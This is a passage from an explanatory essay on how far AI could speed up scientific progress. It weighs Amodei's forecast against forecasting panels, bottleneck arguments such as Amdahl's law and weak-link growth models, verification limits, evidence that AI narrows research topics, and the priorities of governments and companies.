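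He concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He thinks this could include prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, and lifespans of about 150 years, though he says he did not use a rigorous method to make the list. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments can't begin until the results of others are known.

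The tenfold figure depends on more than the claim about major discoveries. If they account for half of progress in biology and only they come ten times faster, biology as a whole speeds up about five and a half times. The rest of progress has to accelerate too, and Amodei thinks most of it follows from the major discoveries.

A more serious weakness is that all his historical evidence comes from successes. In 1990, CRISPR was one of a great many oddities in bacteria. It looks overdue now that we know it works, but Amodei doesn't count the oddities that led nowhere. A scientist who makes several big discoveries may also benefit from the money and staff that the first one brought. His examples suggest that better thinking would have brought some discoveries forward by years, but his figure of ten times as many discoveries is closer to an informed guess than an estimate.

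### AI that improves AI research

Neither Amodei's forecast nor the conservative case of MacAskill and Moorhouse depends on AI rapidly improving itself. If it did, parity could come sooner and research effort could grow much faster afterwards. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems join the workforce that does AI research, and this workforce builds better systems, which then join it too. AI companies are aiming for this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away".

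Many technologies help to improve themselves without causing explosive progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, which went on sale in 1959. It let Xerox's own engineers copy documents faster, which presumably helped them a little with the next model, but then the effect faded. For AI progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of this at roughly even.

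In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain why so much depends on this condition. Under exponential growth, a quantity grows by the same percentage every year. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises as the quantity gets larger, and in theory the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. In practice, something always runs short before then, and growth levels off in an S-shaped curve. Genewein and colleagues do not know where growth would level off for AI research, which AI has only just begun to automate.

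In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimated the loop's current strength. In recent years, each 1% increase in research effort has come with about a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms. That gain adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For those 0.065 points to generate another 1% of research effort, a full point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. Above that threshold, progress accelerates even if the companies add no more people or computers.

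The best available estimate is below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, because it comes from a survey. But they also find that each point has recently raised productivity by more, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

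Such an acceleration might do little for biology. AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms and at other tasks whose answers are quick to check, such as mathematics and programming, but much more slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would also resemble what has happened so far, with mathematics advancing much faster than drug development.

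Amodei expects AI to help build better AI but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. A critic in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that Amodei gives no reason why AI should stop improving once it is slightly better than the best humans. If AI keeps improving past that point, his forecast could be too cautious.

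### What forecasting panels expect

Most specialists expect powerful AI much later than the heads of AI companies do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make monthly forecasts. It reports their answers alongside those of 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests.

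In spring 2026 the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. This meant a system that outperforms at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on nearly all their tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did agree by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who accepted Amodei's whole argument but used the panel's median date would expect his century of progress in biology to happen in the 2050s.

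The panel's forecasts about science vary widely. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The top quarter of experts put the chance at 81% and the bottom quarter at 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). In medicine, the top quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, and the bottom quarter expected 10%.

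On average, the experts also predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, best described events. The figure is therefore not quite a probability.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a small METR study from August 2025 on AI research itself. Experts in the study gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines hardware with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029, while superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap between insiders and everyone else is typical.

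### How earlier forecasts turned out

One event the panel was asked to forecast has in effect already happened. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is a Millennium Prize Problem. A year earlier, the median expert and the median superforecaster had each put the chance that AI would solve or help to solve one of these problems by 2030 at only about 20%.

They may still prove right because of how the question defines a solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem only counts as solved once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and it took seven years for the only prize problem solved before 2026. Mayland therefore gave just 2% for 2027, which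 will almost certainly look accurate. He gave 40% for 2030, mainly because Hassabis had said in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving one. The solution came a few months later than Hassabis suggested, and from a different company.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is a stricter question. The AI has to work independently, so a proof that took months of expert guidance would not count, and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the result. In mid-2026 the forecasters' median date was December 2035, though only 17 people had taken part.

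A larger test was a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the first 38 questions whose answers became known. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four tests of AI, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

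Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were close to the actual results on most tests. For instance, forecasters expected a score of 40% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model got 40.7%. Their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

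But even a forecast for the same year can go out of date quickly. In the spring 2026 round, the median expert expected that by December the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

These errors make the panel's late dates for powerful AI less convincing, but they don't all suggest faster progress. The people who underestimated AI in 2022 overestimated physical technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to be removing 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and the actual figure was about 10,000. These are only two technologies, but both depended on equipment that somebody had to build and run, and so would much of Amodei's compressed century.

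## What could hold the acceleration back?

Amodei doesn't expect intelligence alone to deliver his compressed century. He compares the problem to an air force with too few planes, which gains little by training more pilots. A world with plenty of intelligence may likewise lack something else, so he asks how much and how soon greater intelligence would help with a given task. His critics mostly accept the question but are more pessimistic about the answer.

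### Five limits

The first limit on Amodei's list is the speed of the outside world. An experiment on cells can take days or weeks, one on animals months, and one on people years or decades. Many experiments also have to run one after another, and running more copies of an AI model doesn't shorten the sequence.

He also expects research to run short of data. Particle physicists already have many more theories than they can test, because only accelerators produce the measurements needed to choose between them. Smarter theorists might mostly produce more untested theories. New accelerators take a long time to build. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and recorded its first collisions in 2009.

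Intrinsic complexity could also hold the acceleration back. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days. Amodei thinks even very powerful AI could predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people can now.

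Human constraints, such as laws, habits and clinical trial requirements, could also slow progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example from 2020, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held its advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. The FDA must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, which may explain part of the wait. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but predicts slower progress because human failings and existing institutions will get in the way more than he thinks.

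Physical laws are the last limit, and the only one Amodei treats as absolute. A command sent at the speed of light takes about four hours to reach a spacecraft near Neptune, whether a person or an AI sends it.

Amodei expects AI to find ways round the other limits over time, for instance by learning from cells what now requires live animals, or by helping to redesign clinical trials. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further, doubting that anyone can be confident a given bottleneck is unavoidable when AI could put more thought into it than civilisation has ever put into anything.

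Researchers have to show that a shortcut works, and often they can do so only with the slow method it would replace. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming that this would prevent deaths. When researchers ran a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

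Suppose AI makes a share p of a project's time go s times faster and leaves the rest alone. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 60% of the work in a ten-year project 100 times faster, six years shrink to about three weeks. The other four years remain, so the whole project goes only about 2.5 times faster, and speeding up the AI further would barely help. For the project to go ten times faster, AI would have to do at least 90% of the work, and at exactly 90% it would have to do its share instantly. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

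*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) gives typical lengths for the stages of a drug programme at a large company. The last column below assumes that AI makes the first two stages 100 times faster. That assumption is generous, because chemists still have to make and test the molecules.

| Stage | Usual length | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the target | 1 year | 4 days |
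| Turning one into a candidate drug | 3.5 years | 2 weeks |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 year | 1 year |
| Phase 1 trial | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Phase 2 trial | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Phase 3 trial | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Application and review | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Total | 13.5 years | About 9 years |

AI speeds up finding and designing a drug, which take a third of the programme's time. If these stages took no time, the whole programme would be about 1.5 times as fast. For a tenfold gain, it would have to take 16 months, and even then the safety tests, trials and review would have to go almost seven times as fast.

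However, the formula describes how long one drug takes, and Amodei's forecast depends more on how many drugs arrive. AI could design many at once. Suppose ten times as many drugs begin safety tests each year from the start of the decade, with enough patients and money to test them all. The extra drugs would take nine years to reach the market, so the decade would bring nine years of drugs at the old rate and one year at ten times that rate, or 19 years' worth. The following decade would bring a century's worth. On these assumptions, slow trials delay the compressed century by about nine years but don't prevent it.

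Amodei thinks the trials themselves could be much shorter, and that much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average new cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need huge studies to distinguish such a small benefit from chance. The number of patients they need falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. His example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which he says won approval in nine months. He thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for drugs that work very well. With one year in place of nine, the same calculation gives 91 years' worth of drugs in the first decade.

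So much depends on whether COVID vaccines are a good guide to other treatments. The Pfizer-BioNTech trial showed that its vaccine worked in under four months because the virus was spreading fast. Among more than 40,000 volunteers, 170 soon fell ill, and 162 of those had received the placebo. Trials of very effective drugs for advanced cancers might also produce results quickly. But a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease has to wait until some of the untreated patients develop it, however well the drug works. Amodei accepts that ageing presents this problem too, and hopes that biological markers would reveal a treatment's effect early. Researchers would then have to confirm that those markers predict longer lives, which the heart drugs show they can't assume.

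### Weak links

Economists have built the same idea into models of growth. In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, including many services, take up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Likewise, even if AI automates almost every step in producing new ideas, the few steps it can't do may keep growth from exploding.

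In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) tries to quantify this. He treats research as a collection of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. A parameter θ measures how much a weak task holds back the rest. He mostly uses θ = −1, which combines the tasks as Amdahl's law does.

Equipment and other non-labour costs account for about a third of research spending. Jones calculates that making this third infinitely productive would make progress 2.25 times as fast. The bottleneck formula gives only 1.5 times. His figure is higher because a laboratory can move the money it saves to the remaining tasks, which helps when technicians are scarce but not when everybody is waiting for patients to get better. AI also can't replace buildings or microscopes. If it performed only half of the non-labour tasks, infinitely well, progress would be 1.44 times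 as fast.

Much larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. In this model, the speedup depends far more on the range of tasks AI can do than on how well it does them. If AI took over a quarter of people's research tasks, progress could speed up at most fourfold, however intelligent the AI. Taking over about half would make a tenfold gain possible, and taking over 90% would raise the limit to 225-fold.

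Some evidence supports θ = −1. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) estimated about that value for the median field, but they did so by studying how the abilities of human team members combine, which may be a poor guide to machines. Jones also argues that computers now do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

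Charles Jones (2026) makes a similar comparison in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. He says this is because people still have to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. This explains well why earlier computers had a limited effect, but it is less convincing for systems that already propose hypotheses and choose experiments. Amodei's powerful AI would by definition do most of the thinking that used to limit what computers could contribute.

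Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how weak links would affect the whole economy. Software makes up about 2% of American output, and they find that making it infinitely productive would raise total output by about 2% or less. Making half of all paid work infinitely productive would raise total output by less than a fifth, under their preferred assumption about how hard it is to substitute one task for another.

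Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy that gradually automates both production and research. If automation continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Because these results differ so much, the model is better for showing what matters than for making predictions. Some of its inputs are also uncertain. In a step they call "heroic", Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in the past.

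The weak-links argument can also mislead people about how faster science would affect their lives. Coey (2025) objects that AI could transform large parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards even if total output grows slowly. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

For science, the most useful reply to the bottleneck argument is that progress is an average across fields. A drug programme can't skip its trials, so its slowest step sets its pace, but those trials don't delay mathematics. Benjamin Jones answers that the economy has a second bottleneck, because its slowest industries hold back total output. Similarly, he argues that a cure for cancer adds less to the human lifespan if heart disease and dementia remain. His argument is a strong objection to predictions of a century of economic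 growth in a decade, but a much weaker one to predictions of a century of progress in a particular science.

Even a small acceleration would matter eventually. Jones considers a rise in productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year. After 150 years at the higher rate, people would be nearly 50 times as well off as today, instead of about 15 times.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will change the world at about the speed of earlier general-purpose technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their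 factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

They are probably right about how long hospitals will take to change. But their argument applies better to using discoveries than to making them. OpenAI didn't need any university to reorganise before it published hundreds of mathematical results, and a drug company can redesign its own laboratories without persuading the rest of its industry to do the same.

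A second essay, *Could AI slow science?* (2025), is more pessimistic about discovery itself. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that scientists have published ever more papers for decades without a matching rise in progress. They infer that a shortage of papers isn't holding science back, so using AI to write more of them wouldn't speed it up. They also worry that AI lets scientists make good predictions with a mistaken theory and so delays the search for a better one.

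There is evidence that AI spreads errors. A 2023 review of reported cases found that a mistake called data leakage had affected at least 294 papers in 17 fields. Data leakage occurs when a model learns something during training about the answers it will later have to predict, so it looks more accurate than it is.

The historical argument is less secure. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes the same puzzle, that the world has added a great many researchers while progress has stayed steady, and suggests that new ideas face barriers to being put into practice. But we would see the same pattern if ideas were getting harder to find, as in the idea production function, and in that case science needs more effort. The record so far can't settle which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

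### The queue for verification

King fears that a million AI agents would create a queue for laboratory tests, which is one case of a wider problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as AI gets cheaper, the main limit on growth becomes the cost of people checking its work.

Peer review is already under strain. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the largest in machine learning, received almost 20,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, up from fewer than 12,000 the year before. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined about 76,000 reviews of those papers and judged that 21% were entirely AI-written. Its detector will have made some mistakes, but many reviewers had evidently stopped checking papers themselves.

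Software maintainers had a similar experience. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the cURL project, stopped paying for reports of security flaws, largely because he was receiving so many worthless reports written with AI. Fewer than one in 20 of the reports from 2025 had identified a real flaw. AI has since found many genuine flaws in cURL, so the problem is partly the quality of the reports, but someone still has to examine every one.

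In mathematics, a queue can disappear quickly when a machine can do the checking. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of referees would say only that they were 99% certain of it. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to write the proof in a form a computer could check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof in a day. People still have to check the formal statement, but that is far less work than checking the whole argument.

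No such checker exists for a claim about leukaemia, so the best hope there is to learn more from each experiment. King's group tested this in 2004 with a robot that had to work out the functions of yeast genes. Choosing the experiments that would best separate the rival hypotheses cost a hundredth as much as choosing at random, and a third as much as always choosing the cheapest. However, the robot did only about as well as human scientists on the same task. Most laboratories don't choose experiments at random, so AI will save them much less than a factor of 100.

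Simulation can shorten the queue further by eliminating bad candidates before anybody makes them. It works best where scientists already understand the physics, and is least reliable for whole organisms, where scientists need it most. Robots can run many experiments at once and work through the night, but they can't make cells grow faster.

### Where each side is right

In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) distinguishes fields by whether they need physical testing. Almost every stage of software development happens inside a computer, so AI can propose, build, test and revise thousands of times, whereas drugs and computer chips need physical tests. Benjamin Jones, who emphasises bottlenecks, agrees that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design. The sceptics are wrong about the pace of results in these fields, although human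 understanding of those results may lag well behind.

The scarcity of chips could slow AI research, because its experiments need them. Cunningham and colleagues say that shortages of data, computing power for experiments, or human judgement about what to try could weaken the loop in which AI improves AI. Algorithms have tended to improve while companies were buying more chips, so nobody knows how fast they would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing.

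Particle physics, research on ageing and the prevention of slowly developing diseases are at the other end. The sceptics are right about these fields, at least for the first decade. AI may analyse each collision or blood sample far better than people do, but it can't compress fifteen years of construction or follow-up into eighteen months.

Most of chemistry, materials science and cell biology lies somewhere between. A typical experiment takes hours or weeks, but scientists can run many at once, so the main limit is the number of robots, instruments and skilled technicians. Governments and companies can add more of all three, given money and time, so how fast these fields move will depend heavily on how much laboratory capacity they decide to pay for.

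## Does AI change which questions science asks?

AI can change the direction of research in two ways. It makes some questions much easier to answer than others, which gives scientists a reason to switch to those questions. The organisations that own or pay for AI systems also decide what to use them for. The evidence for the second effect is stronger.

### AI papers cover slightly less ground

The largest study of the first effect, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excluded mathematics and computer science, where many papers invent AI methods instead of applying them.

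They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI. On papers that experts had labelled, it scored 0.875, where 1 means finding every AI paper and flagging no others. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders over a year earlier. An ambitious young researcher could easily take that as a reason to use AI.

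A second model then placed each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random from a field, measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects in all six fields and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

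Hao and colleagues compare AI papers with other papers in the same field, not science before AI with science after it. Their method therefore can't show that AI is shrinking the range of topics scientists study, which is how they describe the result. The other 99% of papers may cover as wide a range as ever. The 5% figure is also a distance, so it doesn't mean that 5% of topics have disappeared.

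The cause of the difference is also unclear. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster in topics with plentiful data, while a topic's earlier impact and its priority for funders made almost no difference. AI may have drawn scientists towards those topics. Or scientists who already worked on them may have adopted AI first because it was most useful there, in which case nobody had to change subject. The gains in papers and citations are similarly hard to attribute to AI. They persist among scientists with similar early careers, but those scientists can still differ in ambition or resources. Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish cause. A stronger study would follow the same scientists before and after they got access to AI, ideally with a lottery deciding who got it first.

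*When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that, in most fields, the share of papers on the five biggest topics was 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI than among the rest. Papers that used other methods were no more concentrated than papers that reported no method, which helps to rule out the explanation that any paper built around a specialised method is likely to be on a popular topic.

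If scientists use AI where data are available, past funders have already influenced which questions it is used to study. Google DeepMind could train AlphaFold because biologists had been depositing protein structures in a public archive since 1971. Someone who funds a large dataset on soil fungi today may likewise determine whether AI is useful to soil scientists in ten years.

### Do machines think alike?

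A small loss of breadth would matter less if scientists noticed it and could correct it. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue that scientists may not notice. They fear that AI will create scientific monocultures, in which one approach to research crowds out the others. Science would then produce fewer new ideas and be more vulnerable to errors, because fewer people would be using other methods that could catch them.

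They describe two kinds of monoculture. In a monoculture of knowing, scientists favour the questions that suit AI, such as those they can answer by finding patterns in large datasets. In a monoculture of knowers, scientists treat AI as a neutral observer, even though its training data and developers give it a particular point of view.

Some psychologists have proposed replacing human volunteers with language models that imitate them. A laboratory could run a questionnaire on these models thousands of times in an afternoon, but it couldn't use them to study how people behave in a crowd or bring up a child. Psychologists might come to favour questionnaires while believing they were still studying the whole of human behaviour. Messeri and Crockett call this an "illusion of exploratory breadth", and they don't expect better models to prevent it, because it comes from how much scientists trust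 their tools. They don't measure how common such illusions are. The *Nature* study fits their claim that AI research is narrower, but it doesn't show that anybody is mistaken about how narrow it is.

Researchers can test AI agents more directly than they can test scientists, because they control what the agents read. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave five agent systems small sets of related papers and asked for research ideas. They ran the systems with five language models and collected 219,655 ideas across 155 areas of research. Although the agents were always told to be novel, their ideas were 7.5% less varied than human papers from the same areas, and stayed closer to the starting papers than later human work that cited those papers. The ideas were less varied in all 12 fields except mathematics.

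The test may have produced part of this gap. An idea that draws on five papers will tend to fall somewhere between them, so a collection of such ideas is likely to look less varied than the papers. Four of the five models were also small by the standards of 2026. But the strongest, GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas, so more capable models won't necessarily produce more variety.

King agrees that a system trained on the scientific literature absorbs its fashions and may repeat a consensus that is wrong, but he thinks designers can solve this problem. He would build AI Scientists from parts that differ in their training data, architecture and methods of reasoning, and make some of them critics. When the parts gave different answers, the system would look for an experiment that could decide between them instead of averaging them.

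Tang and Yang's results give this idea modest support. Ideas from different models varied more than ideas from a single model, enough to close a little over a third of the gap with human papers. The design of the agents mattered too. Agent Laboratory, in which several agents with different roles discuss each proposal, produced ideas that were almost as far from the starting papers as later human work was. But its ideas were also more alike than those of any other system.

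The effect could also reverse as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes it easier to fill gaps in well-understood subjects, so scientists do more incremental work. Above some level of capability, they turn to more novel research instead. AI may be close to that level in mathematics, where a system that can attempt 4,000 problems doesn't have to concentrate on the fashionable ones. But OpenAI's famous results were on problems that people had posed, so they are much better evidence that AI can answer questions than that it can find new ones.

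### Research follows the money

Economists call the second effect directed technical change. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, models it with two competing technologies, such as clean and dirty energy, or preventing and curing disease. Inventors work on whichever they expect to be more profitable. Profitability depends on the number of buyers, the profit on each sale and the cost of other inputs, and governments can change all of these through taxes, subsidies and regulation. Past advances also make further advances in the same technology easier, so an early lead tends to last.

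One of his examples comes from the American Civil War, when the Union navy's blockade cut Britain off from cotton from the southern states. British mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines handled badly. Patents for spinning machines then rose sharply as inventors responded. Patents for weaving, where the type of cotton mattered less, did not rise in the same way.

Modern drug companies respond to their markets too. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) studied how the changing age of the American population affected demand for different types of drug. When the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1%, the number of new drugs of that type, including generic copies, rose by 4% to 6%.

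Profit can be a poor guide to what people need. Acemoglu estimates from company accounts that American firms selling preventive health technologies charge about 46% more than the cost of producing one more unit, while those selling treatments charge about 170% more. Yet in a sample of 71 new technologies, the preventive ones gave about 60% more healthy life per dollar. He says the accounts are rough evidence, but they suggest that companies have a strong incentive to neglect prevention.

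Rich countries also do most of the world's research, and they tend to study their own problems. Acemoglu cites Moscona and Sastry, who found that plant breeders mostly develop crops to resist the pests of the United States and other Western countries. They estimate that world farm output could be about 58% higher if breeders focused more on conditions in poorer countries. In medicine, Acemoglu and three co-authors found that research responds to the amount of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones.

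Profit seems to have less influence on basic science. In 2006 the US government began helping older people pay for prescription drugs through Medicare Part D, which greatly enlarged the market for some drugs. *Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) found no effect on biomedical research over the next ten years, apart from limited signs of a response among company scientists doing applied work. University biologists may care more about whether a problem is interesting than about its eventual market.

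Who does the research therefore matters. Kratsios (2026) says in the White House report *Science: A New Golden Age* that American companies spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and universities together. If AI moves more basic science into companies, more of it will probably be aimed at profit.

### Who owns the machines?

King hopes AI will open advanced research to small universities, partly because scientists can rent automated laboratories over the internet. He also fears a scientific aristocracy, because advanced models, computers, private datasets and the laboratories themselves are expensive. If a few organisations own most of these, they may decide which questions the best AI Scientists study.

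*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that companies owned about 80% of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers by early 2025, up from 40% in 2019. About 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. The data cover only a fraction of the world's machines, so these shares are approximate, but universities and most countries clearly own very little.

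Nobody seems to have made a similar count of automated laboratories. Some are public, including A-Lab, and Carnegie Mellon University agreed in 2021 to build a $40 million laboratory that scientists could run remotely. Private investors can spend far more. Periodic Labs, a start-up that wants AI to run its own experiments in physics and chemistry, raised $300 million in its first funding round in 2025. The same year, the British government promised £137 million (about $180 million) for its entire AI for Science Strategy.

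Both of King's possibilities could come true at once, with many more people able to do advanced research and fewer deciding what the most powerful systems work on. OpenAI says that its mathematical advances in August 2026 cost less than $2,000 per problem. A small university can afford that for a question it cares about, but it can't afford to train the model and may not have access to the best one.

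King regards the choice of objectives as political. He worries that companies may favor profitable products over work on neglected diseases, and that governments may favor military or industrial strength. He wants the people affected to take part in the decision, for instance through patient groups and public consultations. This could make the choice fairer, but the public may not choose more wisely than companies. Voters in rich countries might also favor research on their own countries' diseases.

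### What governments say they want

Governments have been fairly open about their goals. The order that created the Genesis Mission, published in the Federal Register, describes "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* quotes the order's other aims, including stronger national security, "energy dominance" and a better return on public research spending.

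Kratsios also wants the United States to beat its rivals, but his report gives scientists a larger role. It proposes more support for individual researchers, faster grants, and ways for a single reviewer to back an unconventional idea. Its test of success is whether scientists in ten years can pursue vital questions that they can't pursue now. These stated aims are weak evidence of the Trump administration's intentions, because it had proposed deep cuts to research and tried to let political appointees cancel grants, as Ars Technica's *White House report says Trump can usher in a "new golden age" of science* (2026) points out.

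Britain's AI for Science Strategy starts with drug discovery. China's AI Plus plan, which the State Council published in August 2025, puts science first among six areas that AI is meant to transform. Scientists have also written a statement, *The Stockholm Declaration on AI for Science*, which came out of a workshop near Stockholm in October 2023. Its signatories, including King and Kitano, promise to use AI in science "as a power for good".

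| Programme | Main stated purpose | Fields or problems it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (United States) | Technological dominance, security, energy and productivity | Manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science, semiconductors |
| *Science: A New Golden Age* (United States) | National leadership and greater freedom for scientists | AI, quantum science, nuclear technology |
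| AI for Science Strategy (Britain) | Scientific leadership, economic growth and better health | Medical research, engineering biology, materials, quantum technologies |
| AI Plus (China) | Faster major discoveries, and an economy and society built around AI by 2035 | Biomanufacturing, quantum technology, 6G communications |
| *The Stockholm Declaration* | Automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, for the good of humanity | Climate change, the environment, food, disease, pandemics, inequality |

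The three governments give different reasons but choose similar fields, and all emphasise biotechnology and quantum technology. They may be copying one another, or AI may currently look most useful in these fields. Either way, a change of government might affect the choice of fields less than the speeches suggest. Some priorities do differ, since an earlier Chinese programme, from 2023, prioritised crop breeding, while the American list includes nuclear energy.

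The Stockholm Declaration covers by far the widest range of human needs, but it provides no money or computers. Its goals can affect research only if organisations with money and computers adopt them.

### The case of antibiotics

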